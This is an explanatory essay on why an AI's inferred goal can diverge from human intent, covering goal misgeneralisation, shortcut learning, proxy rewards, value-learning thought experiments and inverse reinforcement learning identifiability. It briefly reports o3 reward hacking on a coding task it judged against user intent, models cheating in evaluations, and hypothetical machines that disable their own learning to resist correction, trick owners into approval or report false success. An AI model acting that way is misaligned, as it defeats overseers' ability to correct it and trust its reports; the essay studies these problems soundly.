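# Why an AI's inferred goal can differ from the intent behind human examples

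## What it means to infer a goal from examples

People often want a machine to produce a result they can recognise but cannot define, such as a well-kept desk. So they give it evidence of what they want by performing the task, marking results as good or bad, picking the better of two attempts, or writing a rough scoring rule. The machine must then infer the goal from this evidence. The *intended goal* is what the person wanted, including conditions that nobody stated. The *inferred goal* is the one that best describes what the machine pursues, or scores highly, after learning from the examples. The two can differ even when the machine gets every example right, because examples usually have some *surface feature*, a property that accompanies the desired outcome but is not why anyone wants it.

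The word "goal" applies only loosely to machines. Singapore AISI's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), a survey of research priorities in AI safety, notes that scientists still largely do not understand what coherent goals, if any, the most advanced systems have. An inferred goal is therefore a summary of behaviour. If a photo classifier's outputs follow brightness, its inferred goal is brightness, regardless of how it works internally.

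### How people show what they want

*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) surveys the kinds of evidence a robot can learn from. A *demonstration* is a recorded example of a person, or another expert, doing the task. A *preference label* is a judgement that one of two behaviours or answers is better. A person can also write a *reward function*, a rule that gives each state or behaviour a number for the system to maximise. Some evidence is accidental. Someone who lunges for the off switch reveals that the robot was about to do something bad, and shoes lined up by the door show that somebody cared enough to arrange them.

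Jeon and colleagues treat each human example as a choice among options, from which the learner infers the reward behind it. Their model allows for mistakes. If one option beats another by a reward of *d*, the odds that the person picks the better one are e^(β*d*), where β measures how reliably the person chooses. At β = 0 the person is equally likely to pick either option, and at very high β they almost never pick the worse one.

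Their example is a robot that has to cross a room with a rug in it. If a person compares two paths that both reach the far side and prefers the one that goes around the rug, the robot can rule out every reward function that rewards walking over the rug. It still can't tell whether reaching the far side matters, because both paths got there. A demonstration of the same walk rules out more, because the person could have gone anywhere, including places short of the far side. But a demonstration doesn't come with a list of those alternatives, so the learner has to assume one, and a wrong assumption leads to a wrong reward.

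Any reward that the designer writes down or the system learns is a *proxy reward*, a stand-in for the true reward that would express the intended goal. For example, *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) describes user ratings as a proxy for helpful conversation and passing automated tests as a proxy for working code.

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, trained agents, represented as simulated mice, in mazes where the cheese was usually in the top left corner. An agent's *policy* is the rule that determines what it does in each situation, which here means which way the mouse steps from each square of each maze. "Go to the cheese" and "go to the corner" produce the same steps in most training mazes. A *distribution shift* is a change between the situations in training and those the agent meets later. In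 this case, the cheese can now be anywhere in the maze. If the mouse still navigates skilfully but goes to the empty corner, it shows *goal misgeneralisation*, the competent pursuit of the wrong goal. A mouse that kept bumping into walls would have a different and less worrying defect.

### A worked example: the tidy desks

Suppose the office manager gives a system 100 photographs of desks, each with the label "good" or "bad". A note on each records whether the owner could produce a document on request. The manager wants owners to be able to find things. The system weighs two rules:

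- a desk is good if the papers sit in stacks;
- a desk is good if the owner can find things.

In these 100 photographs the two properties always go together, so both rules fit all 100 labels. Suppose also that the manager's hand slips now and then, so that 5% of labels come out wrong at random. Under either rule, each correct-looking label then has a probability of 0.95, and the whole run of 100 has a probability of 0.95^100, or about 0.006. What matters for choosing between the rules is the ratio of the two probabilities, through Bayes' rule:

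odds after the labels = odds before the labels × (probability of the labels under "can find things" ÷ probability of the labels under "stacks")

The ratio here is exactly 1, and even a million more photographs of the same kind would not change it. The odds therefore stay at the learner's *prior*, meaning whatever it favoured before it saw any examples.

On the next desk, a cleaner has swept the papers into neat piles and the owner can find nothing. The manager labels it "bad". That label has a probability of 0.95 if the rule is findability and 0.05 if it is stacking, so it multiplies the odds of findability over stacking by 0.95/0.05 = 19. This desk is a *separating example*, meaning one that should get different labels under the two candidate goals. Two such desks, both labeled "bad", multiply the odds by 19 × 19 = 361.

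What the system concludes from that depends on its prior. Suppose it started with odds of 10 to 1 in favour of stacks, perhaps because piles of paper are easy to pick out in a photograph. The 100 original photographs leave those odds unchanged. One separating example shifts them to 19 to 10 in favour of findability, a probability of about 66%, and a second raises the probability to about 97%. If the prior odds had been 1,000 to 1, the system would have needed three separating examples to favour findability.

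The calculation assumes that the manager's labeling errors are random. Even if they are, a 20% error rate means that a separating example changes the odds by a factor of 4 instead of 19, and if the manager mislabels one of two separating examples, they cancel out. Systematic errors are worse. A hurried manager may label from the photograph alone and call the cleaner's piles "good" every time. Each such label shifts the odds by a factor of 19 toward the wrong rule, so collecting more of them only makes the system more confident in that rule. The calculation also compares just two rules. A third, such as "most of the desktop is visible", would need its own separating examples.

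For an ideal reasoner, two examples that separate the intended goal from a proxy are equally strong evidence among a hundred photographs or a million. Ordinary training raises an average score, so the proportion of separating examples matters. A policy that follows the proxy loses points only where the two goals differ, and if such cases are rare, its average is close to the best possible. Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved that such a policy can pass as good enough when the share of separating mazes is no larger than the margin by which training may fall short of the best average. In two of their three simulated tasks, agents under standard training kept the wrong goal until roughly 10% of the mazes were separating ones. In the third, 1% was enough to correct it. A handful of corrective examples in a large training set may therefore do very little for such agents.

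A learner's prior can be implicit in its design and earlier training rather than an explicit list of probabilities. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) refers in its title to one such prior, a preference for simple functions. This preference helps when the intended goal is the simpler one and hurts when the surface feature is simpler, as being in stacks is simpler than being easy to find.

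### Two meanings of "underlying cause"

Saying that the system should learn the underlying cause and ignore the surface is ambiguous, because "underlying cause" has two meanings. It can mean the process that produced the outcome, as when desks are in order because their owners file each paper after using it. It can also mean the person's reason for wanting the outcome, as when a manager wants the desks in order so that their owners can find things.

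A learner can be right about what an action achieves but wrong about why people value it, or the reverse. One robot might correctly work out that filing produces orderly desks, but take filing to be what the manager values. It will file away papers that an owner has spread out to compare, and the owner will lose them. Another robot might know that owners should be able to find their papers, but believe that stacking them by size achieves this, so the owners lose their papers too. Better knowledge of how offices work would correct the second robot's mistake, but it would make the first robot better at filing without changing what it thinks the manager values.

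### The classifier that learned the weather

In the best-known story of a network learning a surface feature, as Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus told it in 1992, the US army trained an early neural network to spot tanks half hidden among trees. The network correctly sorted both the training pictures and others that the researchers had held back, but it failed completely on new pictures taken in the same woods. Someone eventually noticed that the original pictures with tanks were taken on a sunny day and those without tanks on a cloudy one, so the network had learned to tell sunny pictures from cloudy ones.

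The tank story probably never happened. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* collects dozens of tellings and finds that almost every detail varies, including the decade, the army, the kind of tank, and whether the clue was cloud, shadow, time of day or how the film was developed. Soares (2015), in *The Value Learning Problem*, cites the Dreyfus version but swaps the sunny and cloudy days. Nobody has produced an original report. Jeff Kaufman, who also looked for one, points out in *Detecting Tanks* that the Dreyfus paper calls the story a "legend" and offers no source.

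The story probably began with a question from the computer scientist Edward Fredkin. He recalled in 2013 that about fifty years earlier he had heard a talk on a network that detected tanks, and had suggested that it was only telling bright pictures from dim ones. He did not say that anyone confirmed this. The talk was most likely about research by Laveen Kanal and N. C. Randall, which used image processing that removes overall brightness, so his guess may well have been wrong.

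The story is still useful as a thought experiment because it has the same structure as the desks example. The held-back pictures came from the same two days as the training pictures, so they contained no separating examples, and the network's success on them was no evidence that it had learned about tanks. Arbital, a reference site on AI alignment, extends the story to a learner that can ask questions. At least three ideas fit the pictures (tanks, sunny days, bright pixels), and a person in the network's position might ask which one the army meant. A learner already committed to brightness would instead show the user patches of medium brightness. The user would answer "no tank" to each, and the learner would conclude that only very bright pictures count. Questions help when they are about cases where the candidate goals disagree, but these would only test how bright a picture must be.

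Real cases are better evidence. The computer scientist Thomas Dietterich set out to classify 54 kinds of insect from photographs. The students he hired worked through the specimens one kind at a time. The specimens sat in alcohol, and different bubbles formed on different days, so the bubbles were correlated with the kind of insect. The classifier did surprisingly well, but a map of the pixels it used showed that it was relying on the bubbles, not the insects. Rogero cites a system for finding pneumonia in chest scans that learned to detect which hospital a scan came from, since some hospitals had more pneumonia than others. It did much worse on scans from unfamiliar places. Researchers call this shortcut learning. *Shortcut-Resistant CAM Distillation for Long-Tailed Recognition* (2026) repeats a common example, in which a model that has learned to recognize cows in pastures may miss cows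 on beaches.

*The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* argues that the tale also misleads people about which failures are dangerous. Modern image systems usually discard overall brightness in preprocessing, their design favours edges and shapes, and they train on pictures from many sources. People also tend to notice when a classifier fails on new photographs. According to the essay, the greater danger is a system that performs very well at the wrong objective, which no amount of extra data will fix. This correction is fair, but it groups together failures with different causes.

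### Three kinds of failure

The simplest failure is learning the wrong feature. The insect classifier learned to predict the labels from bubbles in the photographs. It had no representation of Dietterich or his purposes, right or wrong. Photographing the insects in random order would have broken the link between bubbles and kinds of insect, so the bubbles would no longer have predicted the labels.

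A system can also treat the examples as the work of someone with aims and still misjudge those aims. Suppose it watches the manager stack papers on a day when the filing cabinet is locked. If it assumes that filing was an option, it will conclude that the manager prefers stacks to files. Its mistake is about which alternatives the manager had, since the observation is accurate and the inference from it is reasonable. Jeon and colleagues identify this assumed list of alternatives as the weak point in learning from demonstrations. Inverse reinforcement learning, the formal study of recovering a reward function from behaviour, depends on assumptions of this sort throughout.

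The remaining failure is to understand the intent but not pursue it. Soares compares this to contraception. Sex evolved for reproduction, but people who learn this do not conclude that contraceptives are wrong. Similarly, a system that can work out what its designers meant has no automatic reason to act on it. The AI researcher Paul Christiano argued in a comment on Arbital's discussion of the tanks that a moderately sophisticated reasoner could predict what a human would say about the ambiguous pictures, so the open question is whether it would be motivated to act on that prediction. A recent example appears in METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), where evaluators asked OpenAI's model o3 whether a plan it had just produced to cheat on a programming task fitted the user's intention, and it answered "no" ten times out of ten.

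The distinction matters because the remedies differ. A system that has learned the wrong feature needs examples in which that feature and the intended one don't appear together. A system that has misread the person needs better information about their circumstances. If the system already knows what the person wants, explaining it more clearly will help little.

Behaviour alone often cannot show which failure has occurred. A robot that keeps stacking papers might be tracking stacks, might believe the manager likes them, or might know the manager doesn't want them and stack anyway. One test is to ask it how the manager would judge the cleaner's neat but useless piles. If it predicts correctly but keeps stacking, this suggests that it knows what the manager wants but doesn't pursue it. The test depends on reliable answers, though. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from Britain's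 AI Security Institute, found that models described their own cheating as wrong less than half the time and often presented it as allowed, possibly because they had misunderstood the rules.

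## Thought experiments about learning values from labelled outcomes

In 2001 the computer scientist Bill Hibbard proposed a way to give a very intelligent machine good values without defining them. Programmers would first train a simple system to recognise happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language. They would then build that recogniser into a more powerful machine, which would act to maximise recognised happiness. Soares uses the proposal to show how an objective can match human wishes in every familiar case and still reward something nobody wants.

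In everyday life, things that look and sound like happy people are happy people. But a machine with manufacturing ability can build enormous numbers of cheap animatronic figures that smile and laugh, and the recogniser will score these far above anything the machine could do for real people.

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky had raised a similar objection, that the machine could fill the galaxy with microscopic smiley faces. As he recounts in *Magical Categories* (2008), Hibbard replied that anyone able to build such a machine could also build a recogniser more accurate than any human, which tiny pictures of faces would not fool. Yudkowsky agreed that such pictures are easy to distinguish from human faces. But whether a microscopic smiley face counts as a smile depends on Hibbard's purpose in using the word, which can't be learned from the labelled faces. Even a perfect concept of a smile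 would not be enough, since the machine could wire people's faces into permanent smiles. According to Soares, Hibbard acknowledged the flaw in 2012.

### Variables left out of the objective

Soares analyses the animatronics with three quantities: the number of human-shaped objects that appear happy, their average size, and how much they matter morally. The last two hardly vary in ordinary experience. Hibbard's objective includes only the number, so it doesn't constrain the other two. A machine with 1,000 tonnes of material could make 20,000 figures of 50 kg each or a billion figures of one gram each, and the billion would score higher on the objective.

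The computer scientist Stuart Russell described the general pattern in *Of Myths and Moonshine* (2014). If a system optimises a function of *n* variables and the objective depends on only *k* of them, it will often push the rest to extreme values. If people care about one of the remaining variables, the result can be very bad. Here *n* is 3 and *k* is 1. *Edge Instantiation* adds that, of the many things that might pass as a smile, the highest-scoring one tends to lie at an edge of what is possible, and that this tendency is systematic rather than bad luck.

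*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021) proves a formal version of this. The theorem assumes that the proxy reward always rises with the attributes it includes, that it omits at least one attribute people care about, and that all the attributes compete for the same resources. If the optimisation settles, every omitted attribute ends up at its minimum, because until then the system can raise the score by shifting resources from omitted attributes to included ones. However, the optimisation may never settle, and if it does, the final state is not necessarily worse than the starting one.

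Russell's pattern is also less obvious when the target is modest. *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation* considers a machine that makes widgets. If it has to make as many as possible, seizing the world's resources would help. If it only has to make 15, ordinary production would seem to be enough. But suppose its reward is −(*v* − 15)², where *v* is the number it actually makes. Its expected reward is then

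−(variance of *v*) − (average of *v* − 15)²

An ordinary factory that averages 15 widgets, with a standard deviation of 2, has an expected reward of −4. If the machine took control of its suppliers and cut the standard deviation to 0.1, the expected reward would rise to −0.01. So even a modest target can reward unusual control over the machine's surroundings. A looser target would weaken this incentive. If any output from 10 to 20 earned the full reward and output followed a bell curve, the ordinary factory would miss the target only about 1% of the time, although a strict maximiser would still gain by eliminating that 1%.

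Forbidding bad plans one at a time does not fix such failures, because the machine is still maximising the count and will use the easiest method the rules still allow. People who hear about these failures often suggest such rules, such as requiring real humans to prevent the use of animatronics, then banning drugs to stop the machine from drugging the humans. Soares replies that it could next stimulate the pleasure centres of their brains directly.

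Designers also cannot forbid what they have not imagined, and a search can exploit a variable nobody thought about. Soares cites a real, low-stakes case from 2002, in which Jon Bird and Paul Layzell used an evolutionary algorithm to design an oscillating circuit. On real hardware, the algorithm turned tracks on the circuit board into a makeshift radio that amplified signals from nearby machines. A simulation that included only the features people considered relevant would have produced an ordinary oscillator.

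### Learning the objective from labels

Soares considers teaching a machine values from examples. A system can learn to recognise cats in video this way, even though nobody can write down a definition of a cat that works. The machine builds a causal model of the world, people label outcomes as good or bad, and the machine uses the labels to adjust its ratings of possible outcomes. It then acts to produce the outcome with the highest rating.

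Suppose the training set rates real happy people high and real people suffering pointlessly low. "Human-shaped things that proclaim happiness" fits every label, so an AI that learned this goal would again produce animatronics. A smiling machine with a low rating would distinguish this goal from the intended one, but people might well leave it out because it seems too obvious to include. Someone who forgets it in training will probably forget it in testing too, so the tests would miss the problem, just as the held-back pictures did in the tank story.

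In *Magical Categories*, Yudkowsky counts the rules a learner has to choose among. A 256-by-256 black-and-white image has 65,536 pixels, so there are 2^65,536 possible images and 2^(2^65,536) possible rules for sorting them into smiles and non-smiles. Each labelled image eliminates half of the remaining rules. A million labels therefore reduce the exponent, a number with almost 20,000 digits, by only a million. The rule the learner chooses depends almost entirely on its prior.

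Some labels are missing because the labellers never faced the relevant question, rather than because they forgot it. Yudkowsky imagines teaching a machine the difference between living and dead people with pictures from ancient Greece, then asking whether it is murder to switch off the life support of someone with severe brain damage. Nobody in ancient Greece was on life support, so the people labelling the pictures would never have had to weigh the considerations this question raises, and their labels could not reflect them. More pictures from the same period would not help, because someone has to think the new case through and make a judgement.

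More labels can correct a mistake only if the machine keeps learning from them. Soares points out that a machine which already rates animatronics highly may predict that more training would lower that rating and lead to fewer animatronics. Its current ratings make that a worse outcome, so it would rate removing its own learning mechanism highly. How the machine interprets the labels also matters. *Superintelligence 21* compares two machines whose owner calls some of their actions "friendly". One is rewarded for hearing the word, so it gains by tricking the owner into saying it. The other treats the word as evidence about what the owner values, and it gains nothing from a trick because that would make the word worse evidence.

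### When a label loses its referent

A machine could learn the right rule and then lose it when its model of the world improves. Soares illustrates this with a machine that programmers train to make diamond. The programmers model physics in terms of atoms, so they label each outcome by how many carbon atoms are bonded to four other carbon atoms. They also write a tool that finds the atoms in the machine's model of the world.

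The machine then develops a better physics, in which the basic objects are protons, neutrons and electrons. The tool looks for basic carbon atoms and finds none, so every plan now appears to produce no diamond unless the old physics is true. Suppose the machine still gives the old physics a probability of one in a million, and that under it one plan would make 1 tonne of diamond and another 2 tonnes. Their expected yields are one gram and two grams. The machine chooses the second plan because of a theory it considers almost certainly false, regardless of what the plan would do under the new physics.

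People would say that "carbon" meant a nucleus with six protons all along. Soares suggests that a machine might reach the same answer by keeping the original training data and using its new model to work out again what the labels described. In 2015 he considered this promising but thought that formalising it would require new ideas. Human chemists revised their model of carbon without losing track of diamonds, so it is clearly possible. A machine could have the same difficulty keeping track of a person, because it may start with a simple model of its operator and later represent that operator as cells, atoms or quantum fields.

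### Which questions to ask

If the labels allow several interpretations, the machine could ask which one its operators meant. Soares calls the task of finding such gaps ambiguity identification, and he doubts that it is easy. He imagines a machine that asks about wind patterns in its first week and differences in elevation in its second, and asks whether happy-looking things need brains only long after the programmers have lost interest. The labels don't show that brains matter more than wind, though people find this obvious.

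A varied training set would eliminate some of the pointless questions. If the happy people stood in both calm and windy places, the labels already suggest that wind makes little difference. The labels can't show whether having a brain matters, because all of the happy people had one. But all of these people also lived on Earth, weighed less than a tonne and were born after the last ice age, so the machine still has to choose which of these shared features to ask about.

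Arbital lists some possible ways to find alternatives to the concept a machine has learned. The machine could look for a narrower rule that still covers the positive examples, or generate new cases from its current rule and check whether they differ systematically from the real ones. It could also block the learned concept and see whether the same labels teach it a different one. With the tank pictures, a machine that couldn't use brightness might learn to recognize tanks. These methods do not rank the concepts by how much people care about them.

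For the ranking, Soares turns to the machine's model of the people themselves. A good enough model would already predict that humans care more about brains than about breezes, and the machine could use it to try to do what its operators mean. Soares sees difficulties with this approach. Suppose an operator has a friend who must go into hiding. The machine could take the friend to safety, or abandon the friend, report success and spend the savings on the operator. An operator who believed the report might prefer the second outcome based on what they could observe. A model of preferences therefore has to cover what is true in the world as well as what people see. The machine might also find it easier to change what the operator wants than to provide it. Soares notes that banning all influence would not work, because even a clarifying question affects the person who answers.

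### Values and the reasons that connect them

In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, the philosopher Paul de Font-Reaulx (2025) tries to explain why people rarely need to ask each other such questions. He is confident that Emmanuel Macron's cousin does not want a scorpion in the bedroom tonight, although he has never met this cousin or seen how the cousin behaves around scorpions. He infers this because people value their health and scorpions threaten it. Most of what anyone values never shows up in their behaviour, so a machine has to predict it from a small sample of behaviour. De Font-Reaulx calls this the value generalisation problem.

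His answer is that values support one another, usually as means to ends. He writes the value of an outcome *o* as

*V*(*o*) = *r*(*o*) + the sum of *o*'s impacts on other outcomes

Here *r*(*o*) is what the outcome is worth for its own sake. Its impact on another outcome is how much it changes that outcome's expected value, according to the person's own beliefs. His example is Miriam, who gets a flu vaccine. Suppose having the flu is worth −100 to her and not having it is worth 0, and she believes the vaccine cuts her risk from 10% to 4%. If she doesn't value being vaccinated for its own sake, the vaccine is worth −4 − (−10) = 6 to her. If she learned that she was already immune, its value would fall to zero.

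A plain list that gives 6 to "vaccinated" and 0 to "no flu" can't predict that change. It records how much Miriam values each outcome but not that she values the vaccine because it protects against flu. Nor can it predict how she would value a new nasal spray that offers the same protection. A system that knew her reason could predict both, just as a system that knows the office manager wants people to find their papers can judge the cleaner's neat piles.

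Leaving out the reasons can also make a machine pursue the means as an end. A machine that took vaccination to be rewarding in itself might vaccinate Miriam every week. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) proves how bad this can get in a deliberately simple world. The agent gets a large reward *M* for each step at the final goal, but after visiting it spends a very long time in a state with zero reward. Each step at a stepping stone to the goal gives a reward of −1. Suppose a proxy reward mistakenly gives the stepping stone *M*/20 instead. The agent then gets the highest average proxy reward by staying at the stepping stone forever, so it never reaches the goal and its true reward is −1 at every step.

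De Font-Reaulx concludes that a machine should easily predict that people want to avoid catastrophes, even ones that have never happened, if it understands that catastrophes threaten almost everything people value. But the machine still has to infer the person's basic values and beliefs, and the same behaviour can have several explanations. For example, Miriam might have had the vaccine because her employer required it. De Font-Reaulx also leaves open what a machine should do when a person's reason for acting rests on a mistake, as when someone smokes only because they believe it is nearly harmless.

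### Does a system trained on human writing already have the concept?

Hibbard's reply to Yudkowsky looks better now than it did in 2008. A language model has been trained on vast numbers of sentences about happy people, fake smiles, robots and drugs before it is given any labelled photographs. Its prior may therefore already favour the ordinary concept of happiness, and the simplest reading of the labels, for that model, may be the intended one.

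Matthew Barnett argued along these lines in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023). His evidence was GPT-4, a model OpenAI released that year, which generally gave sensible answers to ethical questions and did what he meant rather than what he literally said. He grants that Soares and his colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) never claimed that an advanced AI would fail to understand human values. But they expected it to be hard to produce an explicit function that separates good outcomes from bad. Barnett thinks GPT-4 came close to being such a function, because anyone could describe an outcome to it and get a verdict about as good as an average person's. In a 2017 talk, Soares used the enchanted broom that Mickey Mouse orders to fill a cauldron, and that floods the room, as a fairly realistic picture of AI. Barnett did not expect near-future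 systems to fail dramatically at that sort of task.

A related reply concerns the huge number of rules that fit any set of labels. In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope (2024) apply the same reasoning to a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 training problems. There are 100 million possible pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible sums. Of all the functions that get those 992 problems right, the share that also gets at least half of the others right is too small for standard high-precision software to compute. If every such function were equally likely, the network would almost certainly have failed on new problems, but it learned to add. Belrose and Pope conclude that deep learning is "strongly biased toward networks that generalize the way humans want".

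This is a good answer to Yudkowsky's enormous count, since it shows that the count is a poor guide to what training will produce. But most of the functions this answer rules out are arbitrary, while the animatronics problem involves two fairly simple rules. Addition is the only simple rule that fits the 992 problems. When the cheese is usually in the corner of the maze, going to the corner is also a simple rule that fits most of the examples, and the simulated mice learned to do that.

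Judging the outcomes that people describe is also different from searching for the outcome that gets the best judgement. A function that is right about nearly every ordinary case can be badly wrong about a few strange ones, and a powerful search will tend to find those. Belrose and Pope themselves imagine a hospital system that generates many plans for an operation and picks the one that a classifier rates least likely to lead to a malpractice lawsuit. They expect that if the system had enough plans to choose from, it would pick absurd ones, such as having staff clean the operating room constantly and never operate. The example supports their argument that such a system would not scheme against the hospital, but the patient still goes without surgery, which is the kind of failure that Soares had in mind.

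### Understanding an intention and serving it

Yudkowsky commented on Barnett's post that he had never expected a superintelligence to have trouble predicting what people would approve of. He thinks the hard part is getting the right values into a machine's preferences, which is not achieved by getting them into its predictions. Another commenter compared asking GPT-4 what is good to phoning a random stranger and asking them, since both are easy and neither makes a powerful machine act on the answer. A third replied that the comparison is unfair because the stranger is slow and knows little about the decision being made, while a language model's understanding can be part of the system that makes the decision.

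Soares made the same distinction in *Quick takes on "AI is easy to control"* (2023), his response to an essay by Pope and Belrose. He wrote that an AI will figure out what humans want but will not care by default. He returned to his contraception analogy, arguing that if someone bred squirrels to reproduce, the fact that they reproduce well and have never invented birth control would hardly be evidence about what smarter squirrels would do.

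Pope replied under the same post that evolution and machine learning are too different for such an inference. Evolution's outcomes have causes specific to evolution, and there is no reason to expect the same outcomes from training unless it shares those causes. One difference relevant to contraception is that our ancestors had no concept of genetic fitness, so evolution could not attach a desire to it and instead shaped desires for things like sex and sweet food. A language model has a concept of what its users want, and training can in principle connect its behaviour to that concept. But the model also has a concept of what users will approve of, which may fit the training signal equally well. Pope's reply therefore weakens the analogy considerably but does not establish which concept training will select.

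Pope also said that Soares had misread the essay. Pope and Belrose had argued that human values are easy to learn *and* easy to connect to decisions, so an AI should become aligned before it can destroy civilisation. The contraception analogy does not refute this claim, which is about the order in which alignment and that capability emerge during training.

Part of the dispute is about what it means to have a goal. Belrose and Pope regard goals as descriptions of behaviour. They discuss the philosopher Jerry Fodor's puzzle about whether a frog that snaps at flies is aiming at flies or at little black dots. They argue that there is no precise fact of the matter, and that a system that behaves well in every situation it is likely to meet has the right goal in every sense that matters in practice. This view fits the definition of an inferred goal as a summary of behaviour, but it makes whether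 a goal is right depend entirely on which situations are likely. Where nearly every black dot is a fly, a frog that snaps at dots will catch flies, but in a room full of drifting black beads it would go hungry.

Steven Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on "AI is easy to control" by Pope & Belrose*, argues that the case for optimism about controlling AI depends on the type of AI. A language model first learns to predict text, then outputs what it predicts. Its design doesn't cleanly separate expecting the next word from wanting it, so learning how decent people write goes some way towards writing like them. Byrnes thinks future AI may work more like a brain, with separate machinery for predictions and desires. Such a system could model human values very well and still have quite different aims. He finds many of the optimistic arguments plausible for AI trained like today's language models, but irrelevant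 to this brain-like AI.

The commenter Vojta Kovarik took a position between the two camps in the discussion of Barnett's post. In his view, current language models do care about people's preferences, but it is uncertain whether more powerful systems will do so robustly. By this he means that they have no competing aims, generalise to more than winning approval, and hold up under much stronger optimisation. Put this way, the disagreement is more about how often training produces a gap between understanding and motive than about whether such a gap is possible, which nearly everyone here accepts.

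### From possible failures to likely ones

A coherent story about animatronics is enough to show that a machine could fit all its labels and still pursue the wrong goal, but it does not show how likely that is. To argue that it is likely, people often use a counting argument. The argument, as *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* describes it, is that if a space contains many more bad goals than good ones, a bad one is much more likely unless there is a strong reason to expect a good one. The addition example shows that this step is weak, because training does not draw at random from everything that fits the data.

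*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) proves that allowing a proxy to differ from human values by any amount, however small, permits at least one catastrophic proxy. But the proof constructs that proxy specially, and the paper calls it "not particularly natural". According to the paper, the most natural proxies would probably be well aligned when the permitted difference is small.

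An experiment by Tom Goldstein and colleagues, described by Belrose and Pope, shows that a training outcome can be possible but very unlikely. The researchers deliberately searched for image classifiers that did well on the training data and badly on new data, and they found many, often with internal settings close to those of a good network. These bad networks had nearly perfect training scores but got less than 53% of new cases right, where guessing would get 50%. Ordinary training still produced a network that got 98.5% right.

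## What can be proved about reading goals from behaviour

People can let a machine watch what they do instead of labelling outcomes for it. *Inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL) means inferring a reward function from observed behaviour. It reverses ordinary reinforcement learning, which starts with a reward function and looks for a policy that earns as much reward as possible. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced the problem in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), where they described the set of all reward functions for which a given policy is optimal. That set is usually large, and much of the later mathematics is about which reward functions a learner can rule out and what it must assume to do so.

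IRL already has practical uses. In *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rawat and Rust (2026) compare it with similar methods that economists developed independently. The largest published application they know of used 110 million Google Maps trips to estimate how travellers weigh traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. Its recommendations improved route quality by 16–24%. A system like this only has to suggest routes that people like. An inferred reward can help a machine imitate an expert without matching the expert's intentions, as Skalse and Abate (2024) point out in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, but it has to match them if the aim is to find out what the expert wants.

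### The usual assumption about people

A learner needs a rule that connects reward to behaviour. The simplest rule is that people always take the best action. Another common rule, *Boltzmann rationality*, allows for mistakes. It makes the probability that a person takes action *a* in state *s* proportional to

e^(β*Q*(*s*,*a*))

Here *Q*(*s*,*a*) is the total reward the person can expect after taking action *a* in state *s* and acting as well as possible from then on. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, multiplies each reward once for every step of delay, so later rewards count for less. As in the model Jeon and colleagues use, β measures how reliably the person chooses, and people take better actions exponentially more often. But *Q* also includes later consequences, as when someone opens a drawer to get what is inside.

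### Two rewards behind the same behaviour

Suppose a woman stands in a hall with two doors. The left door leads to the study and the right door to the kitchen, and she stays in whichever room she enters. The states are the hall, the study and the kitchen. Let γ be 0.5 and β be 1. She gets a reward of 1 for each step she spends in the study and 0 otherwise. Going left is worth 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125 and so on, which adds up to 1, and going right is worth 0. She therefore goes left with odds of e to 1, or about 2.7 to 1.

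A different reward predicts exactly the same odds. *Potential shaping* assigns a number Φ(*s*), called a potential, to each state and changes the reward for moving from state *s* to state *s′* as follows:

*R′*(*s*,*a*,*s′*) = *R*(*s*,*a*,*s′*) + γΦ(*s′*) − Φ(*s*)

Let Φ be 2 in the study and 0 in the hall and kitchen. Each step in the study is now worth 1 + 0.5 × 2 − 2 = 0, and going through the left door is worth 0 + 0.5 × 2 − 0 = 1. Under this reward, the woman likes going through the left door and doesn't care about being in the study. Going left is still worth 1 in total and going right is still worth 0, so watching her in this house for years would not reveal which reward she has.

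Potential-based shaping assigns each state a number, called its potential. Arriving in a state adds its discounted potential to the reward, and leaving subtracts the same amount. These terms cancel along any path, except for the potential of the starting state, which is the same whatever the person does. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (1999) proves that shaping leaves the optimal policy unchanged in every environment, as does multiplying every reward by the same positive number. Without more knowledge of the environment, no other change to the rewards is guaranteed to preserve the optimal policy.

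With Boltzmann choice, the odds carry some information about the reward's scale. Doubling the woman's reward would raise her odds of going left to e², or about 7.4 to 1. But the learner has to know β to use this, since a stronger preference and more careful choosing can produce the same odds. The shaping ambiguity remains even if β is known. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) states the theorem for rewards attached to states and actions. If the transitions and the discount factor are fixed, two rewards produce the same Boltzmann behaviour exactly when they differ by a potential.

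Now suppose a builder swaps the two rooms, so that the left door leads to the kitchen. The woman should now go right if she wants to be in the study, but still go left if she likes the left door itself. A robot that had learned a reward for the left door in the old house would take her to the kitchen even if she wanted the study.

The two rewards disagree if the learner attached the bonus for going left to the left door itself. If it instead kept the shaping formula and recalculated the bonus for the room that each door now leads to, the right door gets the bonus and going right scores higher under both rewards. Her behaviour in the old house could not show which version was correct, because nobody there ever went left and arrived in the kitchen. The left door is a surface feature, like the corner of the maze where the cheese usually was.

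### What a second environment can reveal

A reward is *identifiable* if unlimited data and the stated assumptions would determine it uniquely. Economists often make a reward identifiable by assuming that they already know the reward for one action in every state. Kang calls this an anchor action and proves that knowing its reward in every state determines all the other rewards. But the inferred reward carries over to new situations only if the anchor is correct. In the house with two doors, an economist who assigned 0 to the value of staying in either room and to the value of going right would recover the door reward.

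An observer watching the woman in the rebuilt house doesn't need to make that guess. Each time she goes right there, the odds of the study reward over the door reward rise by a factor of about 2.7, and five such choices in a row would raise them by a factor of 148. With unlimited data from both houses, the observer could learn that she values the doors equally and that a step in the study is worth 1 more to her than a step in the kitchen. The observer still couldn't tell whether she enjoys both rooms or dislikes both, but this would matter only if she could leave the house.

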